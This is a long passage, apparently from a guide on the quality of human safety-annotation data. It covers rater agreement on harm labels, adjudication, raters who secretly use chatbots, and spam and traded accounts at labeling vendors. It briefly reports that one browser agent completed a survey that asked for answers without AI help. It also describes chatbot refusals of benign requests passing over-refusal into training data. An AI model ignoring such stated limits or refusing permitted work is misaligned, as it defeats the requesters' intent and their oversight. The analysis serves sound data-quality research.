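For a laboratory that is paying to find rare harm, the low kappa mostly reflects a real problem. When 4% of answers are harmful, more than half of a rater's "harmful" labels are wrong, as the last column of the table shows, even though the rater is no worse than before. This problem is harder to see in the measures that give higher values. But kappa is misleading for comparing batches with different rates of harm. Under a contract that requires a kappa of 0.6, these raters would pass on a batch with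 15% harm and fail on one with 4%. It's safer to ask for the four counts, which are enough to calculate all of the agreement measures.

In Mishra and colleagues' sample of 1,050 answers, the AI judge marked 15.5% as harmful, about four times the rate in the whole collection, so harmful answers must have been overrepresented. The same two raters would probably have had a lower kappa on a more typical sample.

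Of the disputed answers, A alone flagged 68 and B alone flagged 10. Slips alone should have produced a fairly even split, so B wanted more evidence before calling an answer harmful. With A flagging 161 answers and B flagging 103, kappa could not have risen above 0.75 even if A had flagged every answer B did. More careful reading wouldn't close that gap, but a ruling on what counts as harmful might.

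In the same study, Mishra and colleagues compared each prompt's original label with the judge's label for the answer. The labels matched on only 50.46% of the collection (kappa 0.06), mainly because models usually gave safe answers to malicious prompts. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since the labels in two of the four prompt sources mark attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not be harmful. Still, if a form asks only "Is this harmful?", one rater may judge the prompt and another the answer, and agreement between two careful raters could be close to chance.

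### Agreement on hard cases

Low agreement sometimes results from choosing difficult items. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) wanted prompts whose harm depends on what the user is trying to achieve. They trained three small classifiers on part of a public dataset, WildGuardMix, and kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 35% and 65%. Six university students labelled these prompts on a four-point scale, from completely safe to completely harmful, without seeing the original labels.

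On 225 prompts with more than one rater, kappa was 0.55 after merging the scale into safe and harmful. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale, but these include disagreements about whether a prompt was safe or harmful, because the two middle points are "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful". If the two merged labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that in more than a fifth of label pairs, one rater chose safe and the other harmful. Raters could also flag a prompt for removal when it made no sense or was too ambiguous. About 11% of the labels were discarded, mostly for that reason, so agreement on all the prompts they were sent would probably have been lower.

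The new labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues trained a classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the new ones. Labels with only moderate agreement can therefore still improve on the ones they replace, but luck could explain a good part of this small gain. For two other classifiers in the paper, the 95% interval extends about 0.012 to each side of the score, slightly more than the 0.011 difference here.

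Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested how language models treat disabled people. Four raters with experience of disability split up 525 answers from three models, with two raters per answer. The two raters disagreed on 143 answers (27.2%), and kappa averaged 0.31. Agreement was among the highest for physical harm, such as telling a blind person to check an egg by touching the hot pan. Kappa was only 0.09, close to chance, for pity and glorification, and 0.18 for erasure, where the model ignores a disability that matters to the question.

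These category figures are rough. Pity had only 11 prompts and 33 answers, so its margin of error is at least 0.3 in either direction. Denial of human rights and advice about hiding one's disability had more disputes than pity or any other category, with a third of the answers disputed in each. Kappa can rank categories differently from the dispute rate because it also depends on how common the harmful label is. A laboratory deciding which guideline to rewrite first should look at both measures.

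Next, somebody has to decide what to do with the disputes. Kim and colleagues gave all 143 to a fifth rater with red-teaming experience, who didn't know which model had written an answer or who had labelled it. This is adjudication, and the fifth rater ruled 57 answers harmful and 86 safe. Their totals also give the harm rate under other rules:

| Treatment of the 143 disputes | Harmful answers | Harm rate |
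|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| The fifth rater decides | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count them as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

Dropping the disputed answers, a common way to get clean data, would have removed nearly half of the answers finally labeled harmful. By the adjudicator's rulings, disputed answers were harmful more than twice as often as agreed ones. But adjudication depends heavily on one person's judgment, and nobody measured whether a different fifth rater would have ruled the same way. The three models ranked the same with and without the disputed answers, so whether to include them matters less for comparing models than for claiming that a particular share of answers is harmful.

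Outside tests of models have a similar problem. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red-teaming and finds that many borrow their criteria for a harmful answer from earlier datasets or judging prompts without stating those criteria. In its own test, eight automatic evaluators scored the same answers, and the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the measured success rate of attacks and, in one comparison, which model looked safer.

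Older results are not much better. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had three reviewers rate the attacker's success in each of 1,000 red-team dialogues. Kappa among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 after merging the scale into success and failure. Without the attacker, it reached 0.55. Some of the disagreement may have come from reviewers' lack of specialist knowledge, because a reviewer who knows no chemistry can't easily tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

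The 63% agreement between researchers and raters that Bai and colleagues reported is from the same period. Raters chose between two answers, so chance agreement would be 50%, and 63% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26. *Safe RLHF* (2023) achieved higher agreement by having raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when giving a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and still only 66.53% for safety when judging each separately.

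### Noise or information

Many developers treat disagreement as noise and remove it by taking a majority vote or asking an adjudicator. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went further than most by using DPO to train a detector away from the minority view. The detector looks for unsafe reasoning in models that work with images. Three AI models judged each example as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and they split two to one on 4,950 of the 9,862 training examples. In these cases, the majority's analysis became the chosen answer in a preference pair and the minority's became the rejected one. Human experts saw only the 287 examples on which all three judges differed. The detector scored well, but a two-to-one vote among language models is weak evidence that the majority label is correct. Xiang and colleagues seem to have known this, since they later used another model to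 check whether some of the detector's apparent errors were really errors in the labels.

One can reasonably argue that disagreement among raters is noise. A model has to give some answer to each request, and a laboratory is entitled to a policy that some raters don't share. A rater asked whether an answer breaks a rule should apply that rule even if they dislike it. Raters also disagree because they get tired or misread things.

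The best-known evidence for the other view, that disagreement carries information about people, is *DICES Dataset* (2023). Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited raters across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and later removed 19 for low-quality work. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets.

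The majority label from 104 raters differed from the label of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. On 30% of conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4%. Individual raters' random mistakes nearly cancel out in a group this large, so the lopsided split points to a consistent difference between the experts and the public, which hiring more raters would not have fixed. The gap is probably smaller on everyday requests, because these conversations were adversarial by design, and a near-tie among 104 people can still go either way.

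The reason for the difference is less clear. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have known the policy better. Alternatively, the policy may be stricter than most people think it should be. A laboratory that wants its policy enforced would respond with training in the first case and might reconsider the policy in the second.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for differences between groups of raters in DICES. They fitted a small set of readable rules, such as "false claim, kind reply, change of subject", to each group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and moved on to Mount Everest; millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and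 raters with a college education objected more than those without. For most groups, the rules picked out conversations that the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on the overall majority's labels would not learn those objections.

However, group membership is a crude guide to what someone will object to. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites work in which raters' moral values, or their individual rating habits, predicted safety labels better than demographic categories did. It still defends demographics as a usable substitute because collecting everyone's values is expensive. Raters with the same professional training can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI answers about mental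 health were appropriate, which the researchers attribute to different clinical frameworks. Having an adjudicator from one school of thought settle the disagreements would have made the labels consistent but excluded the views of the other schools.

Each reading is right for some items. For a label that applies a written policy, the laboratory should end up with one answer, and DICES suggests that a majority vote is an unreliable way to find it. For a label that records whether people find something offensive or demeaning, the spread of opinion is part of the result. In either case the laboratory should store every individual label with the rater's identifier, because it can't recover the individual labels from the majority.

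### Finding the cause of a dispute

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, unclear policy and real differences in values, and point out that each needs its own response. Accidental errors need a different response again. The table adds signs a laboratory can look for.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | Raters change their own labels, in both directions | More labels per item, closer checks on raters |
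| Misunderstood task | Some raters flag safe answers to nasty questions | Fix the form, retrain those raters and redo their items |
| Unclear rule | Disputes gather around one kind of case and shrink after a ruling | Put the ruling in the guidelines and relabel affected items |
| Different values | Raters understand the rule, repeat their labels and still differ | A policy decision, or keep the separate labels |

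Oesterling and colleagues found examples of the middle two in DICES by fitting rules to individual raters. Some raters judged the whole conversation, though the task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or asked a friendly follow-up question about something nasty. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. In all these patterns, raters were harsher than the experts, so the patterns can't explain the far larger group of replies that the experts called unsafe and the crowd called safe. The analysis also appears to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, and a rule fitted to a careless rater may not represent a view.

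A more direct test is to ask the same rater again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) took 50 texts that earlier raters had disagreed about and had 16 people label them as offensive or not, then repeat the task two weeks later. Raters matched their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% agreement between two different raters.

If all raters held the same view, two of them would disagree about as often as one rater disagrees with their own earlier labels. In this experiment, raters changed 25.6% of their own labels and differed from each other on 31.7%. Raters' own inconsistency could therefore account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between them, and only the remaining six percentage points require a stable difference of opinion. This is a strong reason not to treat every dispute as a clash of values. The sample was small and the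 texts were hard, so the proportions could be quite different for clearer kinds of harm.

Raters can disagree with each other while each stays consistent over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, then rescored some of the pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, although the raters agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning. The task did not involve harm, but the design is worth copying because the delay makes it harder to answer from memory and the reversed order reveals any bias towards one side of the screen.

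Having raters label the same items twice works better for describing a whole category than for diagnosing a single item. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that raters who disagree with each other but repeat their own labels indicate a subjective item, while raters who change their own labels indicate an ambiguous one. To test this, they had two researchers sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The sorting didn't match the pattern of repeated labels, and the two researchers had a kappa of only 0.26 with each other on the offensive-language texts.

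To tell whether raters disagree because a rule is unclear or because their values differ, the laboratory can clarify the rule and see whether disagreement falls. Suppose raters disagree on 30% of answers like the earlier borderline case, the warning about mixing cleaners that mentions a closed bathroom. The laboratory adds a ruling on that detail to the guidelines. It then gives the old guidelines to a random half of a fresh group of raters and the new guidelines to the rest, and has everyone label the same answers. If disagreement falls to 10% under the new guidelines and stays near 30% under the old, the unclear rule caused most of the disagreement. If disagreement hardly changes under the new guidelines, and the raters can explain the ruling correctly, they probably object to it.

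The group with the old guidelines is needed because people may label more carefully in any second round. The laboratory should also include some clearly dangerous answers, since a ruling that pushes everyone to label answers "safe" would raise agreement too.

Clarifying a label doesn't always improve agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed a definition of hate speech to one of two groups of raters. Raters who saw it moved their opinions partly towards the definition but didn't agree with each other any more, and agreement was very low overall. The researchers concluded that raters need more detailed instructions. A general definition probably doesn't help raters decide borderline cases, so a ruling on a specific kind of answer is more likely to improve agreement.

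Clarifying the guidelines can raise agreement even when raters' values still differ, because raters can follow a ruling they disagree with, and in a paid job most will. In DisaBench, for example, a ruling that some phrase does not count as pity might raise kappa well above 0.09 while some disabled users still find the phrase pitying. Before making such a ruling, the laboratory should ask the raters it would overrule for their reasons, because their labels will no longer show the objection once the guidelines change.

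## Detecting answers written by a language model

Every agreement check assumes that a person made the judgement. A rater who pastes the task into a chatbot breaks that assumption, and the chatbot's answer may look better than honest work.

### Why raters do it

Raters who are paid a fixed sum per item have an obvious financial reason to use a language model, since finishing each item faster raises their hourly wage. In one 2023 study, workers were paid $1 for a summary that took about four minutes to write, or $15 an hour. A worker who got the summary from a chatbot in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

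Low piece rates probably don't fully explain why workers use language models to write their answers. Contractors on OpenAI projects do it too, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) puts the pay on some of those assignments above $50 an hour. Boredom and tiredness also matter. One dismissed contractor said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

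Annotators are most tempted to use a chatbot on tasks that involve a lot of writing. A demonstration can take hours to write, and a chatbot produces something similar in seconds. The temptation is nearly as strong with written justifications. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of comparisons, annotators write 50 to 250 words on each of two answers and typically another 10 to 50 on the choice between them, so a single comparison can require 550 words. The same guidelines strictly forbid copying text from a chatbot. With adversarial prompts, the difficulty is having to keep thinking of new attacks, and a chatbot can supply twenty variations on an old one.

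### The first measurements

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers around the start of June 2023.

The study trained a small classifier to distinguish human-written summaries from machine-written ones. The human examples came mainly from an earlier run of the task, before ChatGPT existed, and the machine examples were 320 summaries generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time on texts left out of its training. Of the 46 new summaries, it marked 21 (46%) as machine-written with a cut-off of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. The headline range of 33% to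 46% comes from these two cut-offs, and sampling error widens it to between 20% and 61%.

The researchers had no confirmed cases to check the classifier against, but the paste records were consistent with its results. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. Of 13 summaries that contained pasted text but shared little wording with the abstract, it labeled 10 as machine-written.

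A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Among 161 workers (168 in the preprint), they estimated that 33% to 35% had used a language model. They then assigned another 720 workers at random to nine versions of the task. Some workers saw a direct request not to use ChatGPT, some a vaguer request to use their own words, and some no request. The task page also either showed the abstract as an image, blocked copying and pasting, or did neither. The classifier's estimates of machine use were:

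| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the rate by nearly half. Each cell has only about 80 people, so small differences between them mean little.

Directly asking workers not to use ChatGPT, with no other measure, lowered the estimated rate of use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, but the share of workers who admitted using it fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. A ban may reduce admissions more than it reduces use. Of 31 workers with strong evidence against them, such as an impossibly fast time or pasted fragments of the ChatGPT page, only 11 admitted using it.

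Both studies measured anonymous workers on a task that suited chatbots unusually well, so their rates don't transfer to a vendor's vetted raters. Rates also depend heavily on the platform. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher, 2024) found much more self-reported use on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or Clickworker. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where about two-fifths of participants also shared closely related internet addresses. The lower Prolific figure doesn't show that use has declined since 2023, because the task and the detection method were different.

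### Reports from 2026

The best evidence about raters who work for a leading laboratory comes from journalism. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article in 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the contractors said that people had lost their places for using AI. One said this happened all the time and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

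Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it removes an expert immediately once it confirms a case. The dismissals show that the practice persists despite the ban and monitoring, but not what share of answers it affects. Neither Mercor nor the contractors gave a figure.

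An internal document for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, forbids them to use detection software such as GPTZero, on the grounds that it is unreliable. It also forbids them to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. Reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of the em dash and very fast work, and are instructed to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, because raters who know the signs can hide them.

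Academic researchers who pay for human text also receive machine-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed machine-written answers in their data. The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced ones had missed it. The 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, and it may be high because people who have met the problem are more likely to answer a survey about it. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

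Of the researchers who noticed the problem, a little over half excluded suspect answers, about a quarter kept them with a warning label, and 13.6% kept them without special treatment. Some used more than one approach. Nearly 30% took no action against the workers. A laboratory that leaves this decision to its vendor could receive data handled in any of these ways, so the contract should specify how the vendor handles suspect answers.

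### Comparing the means of detection

| Means | Most useful against | What can escape | Innocent cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke and paste records | Pasted answers | Retyped answers | Drafting in another program |
| Writing time | Long answers sent within a minute or two | Output that the rater edits | Easy tasks, fast typists |
| Style across many tasks | Raters who paste output every day | Occasional use | Formal or second-language English |
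| Detection software | Text from a known model on a known task | Reworded text, new models | The same |
| Live interview | Raters who can't explain their own work | Raters who understand the task but outsource the writing | Nerves, forgetting |

Paste records are the most direct evidence, but a single paste is weak evidence. In Xu and Malkin's main conditions, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once. The researchers flagged participants who either copied the survey's text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted something for every open question. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the words from a button on the ChatGPT page, and deleted those words before submitting.

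Raters can defeat these records by retyping a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin think this unlikely because it would save no time, which is plausible for a two-line survey answer. But when a demonstration takes an hour to think through, retyping a chatbot's version takes only ten minutes. Finer records may help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends logging the time between key presses, how long each key is held down and how often the writer uses backspace. Someone composing an answer tends to stop, delete and start again, while someone copying from another window types more evenly.

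Blocking pasting prevents some misuse but also removes the evidence that pasting leaves. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, for example a bare "yes" to an open question. Another 13.7% had no keystroke data, probably because participants had disabled the script that recorded it. A laboratory usually does better to allow pasting and require the vendor to deliver the logs with the answers.

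Writing time is weaker evidence of model use than its popularity suggests. In the survey of researchers, writing time and writing style were the most common signs, at 63.6% each. On Prolific in 2023, workers who admitted using a model finished in 21.9% less time. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users had a median time of 606 seconds, against 372 for everyone else. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbot users are fast. Time is more informative when compared with the answer's length, since few people can compose 300 good words in 90 seconds.

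Style is better evidence of chatbot use across many answers than in one. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. Choosing Turing doesn't prove that a person used a chatbot, but a rater whose answers resemble a chatbot's on forty such questions is hard to explain otherwise. A laboratory can run its own prompts through several popular models and compare their answers with the rater's. Detection becomes harder as people pick up phrasing from the chatbots they read.

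Detection software works best when the laboratory builds it for one task. Veselovsky and colleagues built their own classifier after GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. Theirs was far more accurate, but they had trained it on the same task and model. Velutharambath and colleagues review later work in which detectors were much less accurate on reworded text and unfamiliar subjects, and only five of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-written answers used such tools. The rule against GPTZero on the OpenAI projects therefore looks sensible, particularly if someone can lose a job over a reviewer's verdict.

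Live interviews could help, though none of these studies tested how well they expose chatbot use. Mercor interviews applicants before hiring them. One worker, identified by the pseudonym Katya, spoke on camera to an AI interviewer called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her CV, according to 科技迷M. Such an interview may show that an applicant has the right background, but it can't show who writes the answers a month later. A call during the project would be more useful. The rater could explain two choices from the previous week and write one new answer on a shared screen. If the rater and the interviewer each earn $50 an hour, a 15-minute call costs $25, a small expense on a $500,000 contract.

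Browser agents, which fill in web pages without a person typing, may make some of these records obsolete. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to three of them. Perplexity's agent left paste events in the logs. Anthropic's Claude agent left neither paste events nor ordinary keystrokes, and that absence is also a sign of an agent. When the page asked for answers without AI help, the Claude and Gemini agents refused in all 60 of their combined attempts, while Perplexity's completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. A ban on AI help is therefore worth including on the task page even if raters ignore it, because an agent that reads it may refuse. Newer agents may behave differently.

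### Labels and comparisons without any text

A harm label or a bare preference contains no prose to examine, and agreement between raters can be misleading. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,461 comparisons of model answers. By its measure, GPT-4's choices matched a human rater's more closely than two human experts' choices matched each other, so a rater who copied GPT-4 would have looked better than an expert.

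One remedy is to label the items with a model first, then measure how much raters agree beyond what copying the model would produce. Suppose a chatbot labels 100 answers "safe". Two raters who copy it agree on every answer, and they would still do so if one rater's labels were shuffled among the 100 answers. Two honest raters who both notice the same ten harmful answers that the chatbot missed, and label the rest "safe", also agree on every answer. After shuffling, though, they would agree only about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The score is the agreement rate before shuffling minus the rate after, which is zero for the copiers and 0.18 for the honest pair.

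To test the score, Zhang and colleagues replaced some real raters with simulated cheats, who either copied a model, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference data, a randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best older method. On labels of toxic comments, the improvement was small, from 89% to 91%. The method works best when the laboratory guesses which model the raters are using. Real cheats may be harder to catch than the simulated ones, because those that copied a model did so on every item.

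Even when the answer is a single click, a rater who uses a chatbot has to get the item into it, and copying the text can leave a trace. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) asked people to label posts about well-being on a page that flagged anyone who copied a post's text, and discarded that person's label for the post. A screenshot or phone photo would avoid this check.

### A thousand answers and one detector

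If most raters write their own answers, even a good detector will wrongly flag many human answers. Suppose 10% of 1,000 answers are machine-written, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human answers. It would flag 90 machine-written answers and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged answers would be human.

| | Machine-written | Written by a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
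| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged answers, 45 (one in three) were written by people. If only 2% of all the answers were machine-written, the same detector would flag 67, of which 49 (73%) would be human-written. At 30%, it would flag 305, of which 35 (11%) would be human-written. A vendor's claim of "90% detection" is therefore little help in judging how likely a flagged answer is to be machine-written.

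The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Dropping all 135 flagged answers loses 45 good ones, which the laboratory can replace for a few hundred dollars at most. If each answer came from a different rater, dismissing everyone flagged would mean that 45 honest people lose their work, and the remaining raters would learn that they could be dismissed even if they were honest.

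Checking a second, independent sign can greatly reduce the share of false accusations. Suppose the laboratory checks paste records for the 135 flagged answers, and these look suspicious for 80% of the machine-written answers and 10% of the human ones. That leaves 72 machine-written answers and about 5 human ones, so the share of false accusations falls from 33% to about 6%. However, 28 of the original 100 machine-written answers now go undetected.

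Repeated checks on one rater also help. Over 100 tasks, the detector would flag an honest rater about 5 times on average, and a rater who used a chatbot for one task in five about 22 times. But this assumes that false alarms are equally likely for every rater, which may not be true. Somebody who learned English from textbooks could trigger the detector on every task without using a chatbot. It's fairer to compare suspect answers with something the same rater wrote under supervision.

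Keeping the grounds for suspicion secret stops raters from learning what to hide, but it also leaves an innocent rater unable to answer the accusation. A vendor can keep the signs it looks for private and still let the rater explain the work in a call before deciding whether to dismiss them.

### What it does to safety data

Machine-written answers tend to resemble one another. The answers that Xu and Malkin suspected came from a chatbot were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12) and mentioned more themes, yet were more alike. On Prolific, summaries classified as synthetic scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for those classified as human. In red-team dialogues, similar wording could mean that thousands of attacks test the same few weaknesses, so the laboratory would overestimate how many kinds of attack its model can resist.

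The data may also pick up another model's refusals. Suppose a rater is given the earlier request about a thriller whose villain gasses a flat, for which the guidelines call for a reply that describes the smell and the panic but gives no method. The rater pastes the request into a chatbot, which declines to discuss poison gas, and submits the refusal as a demonstration. The laboratory has then paid for an example that teaches its model to over-refuse, contrary to its own guidelines. When the task is to label harm, the chatbot may refuse to judge at all. Zhang and colleagues left Llama and Gemini out of their experiments because those models refused questions about toxicity. A rater who relied on one of them would have no answer to copy for the nastiest items and might guess.

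When many raters use the same chatbot, its mistakes become systematic errors, and a majority vote will confirm them.

Polished writing can also hide a careless choice. Xu and Malkin's survey included a simple multiple-choice question to test whether people had understood a paragraph. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. The most likely explanation is that they used the chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest. An annotator comparing two responses could similarly pick one at random and have a chatbot write a fluent justification. A reviewer who read the justification would probably approve the work, and the random choice would then be used in training.

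The laboratory also pays for human judgement that it never receives. If a chatbot does a tenth of the work on a $500,000 contract, the laboratory has spent $50,000 on chatbot output.

Cox also warns of "model collapse", in which models trained on machine-written text get worse and worse. International Business Times notes that the reporting doesn't show this has happened at OpenAI. Copied refusals and careless choices are more immediate worries, because they can do harm even if the model keeps improving overall.

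### When the machine's answer is better

Some model-written answers are good. In the published version of the Prolific study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, summaries classified as synthetic kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for those classified as human. Keyword retention had closely tracked people's ratings of quality in the original version of the task. Directly asking workers not to use a model lowered it by 5.8%. A laboratory that only wants accurate summaries could therefore make its data worse by enforcing a ban on models.

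Laboratories also use machine-written data on purpose. Lambert says it has already replaced most human demonstrations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, used language models to label preference pairs under nearly the same guidelines as its human raters. It lists the models used, so anyone who finds a bias in the data can look for its source.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which more than 7,000 raters wrote feedback on model answers and a separate pool edited the answers. The team replaced ChatGPT's turns in the source conversations with text from other models to keep ChatGPT's responses out of the data. It also barred the raters from using language models. A rater who secretly pasted in feedback from ChatGPT would have put its text back into the data, and no one would have known which rows to remove.

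The case for human work is strongest when the laboratory wants to know what people think or what they would try, such as when raters judge whether an answer is demeaning or devise original attacks on a model. For a factual demonstration, it might be better to let the rater use a chatbot openly, pay less, and have the rater check the result. About half of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question on acceptable use would permit some assistance, most often for grammar and polish, while 11.7% would never accept it.

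The guidelines should therefore list the tools permitted for each task and give raters a box to declare what they used. Raters will fill it in honestly only if they won't lose pay for it. Xu and Malkin promised that answers about AI use would not affect payment, but nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, including the 8% flagged in the basic survey.

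## Detecting spam, traded accounts and careless rating

Some raters submit work without using any judgement, which vendors call spam. Others let a stranger work under their name or stop paying attention. A laboratory that looks only at overall error and agreement will have trouble telling these problems from ordinary mistakes.

### How the cheating works

The crudest way to spam a task is to fill the required text box with random letters, a piece of the prompt, or a sentence that fits any pair of answers, such as "Response A is clearer and more helpful". This works as long as nobody reads the text before the payment goes out.

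Raters don't have to write anything when they compare answers or label harm, so they can click through without reading. Some always pick the left-hand answer, and others run a script that picks at random. A lazy rater labeling harm can mark everything "safe", because most items are safe.

One person may also open several accounts, using identity documents borrowed from relatives or bought from strangers. That person can then exceed the limit on tasks per rater, and can keep working if the vendor bans one of the accounts. Majority voting also stops working if one person controls two of the three accounts that label an item and gives the same label from both, because that label always wins. In the earlier example of three raters, the majority's error rate would rise from 2.8% to 10%, the same as for a single rater. Measured agreement would also rise, because two of the three accounts always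 match.

In a traded account, the person who passed the vendor's checks isn't the person doing the work. The owner either sells the login or rents it out for a share of the wages.

Careless raters are who they claim to be and do part of the job. They might read only the opening lines of each answer, or work properly for an hour and then skim.

### "Bulba Experts"

The best-known case of spam at a large vendor comes from Scale AI's work for Google. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about a programme called "Bulba Experts", and Landymore reports its findings in the Futurism article *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to use specialists in relevant fields to train Google's models. Instead, between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with material described in the documents as spam: gibberish, incorrect information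 and "GPT-generated thought processes".

A former queue manager for Remotasks, a platform that Scale owns, reviewed and approved contributors' work. The manager told Inc. that clients required contributors to have certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that there weren't enough people to track down spammers. The team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group, and they spammed every task. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway. Some of those Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

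Scale's countermeasures were blunt. It advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting machine-written text, and memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

A Scale spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. He said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers."

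The former workers and Osborne could both be mostly right. A vendor can pay for a bad task and delete it afterwards, so payments to spammers don't prove that Google received spam. But having a filter doesn't show how much spam gets past it. If Scale caught a spammer in week four, it might already have delivered three weeks of that person's work. To settle the question, someone would have to compare what Scale deleted with what it delivered, and then check what Google threw out before training. In a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes, Inc. says only that the episode "raises the question" whether unqualified workers muddied Google's data. Landymore wonders whether leftover gibberish helps explain the mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but offers no evidence of a link.

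Osborne's reply also covers only spam. A spam filter would probably miss a plausible wrong answer from someone who tries hard but has no chemistry degree. The documents' own definition blurs the distinction between spam and honest mistakes, since "incorrect information" could be either.

### The trade in accounts

People in banned countries have a reason to buy an account from somewhere else. Pay is another reason, because Outlier, Scale's main platform for this work, pays according to the going rate in each worker's country. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by two reporting fellows at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes the resulting market in accounts.

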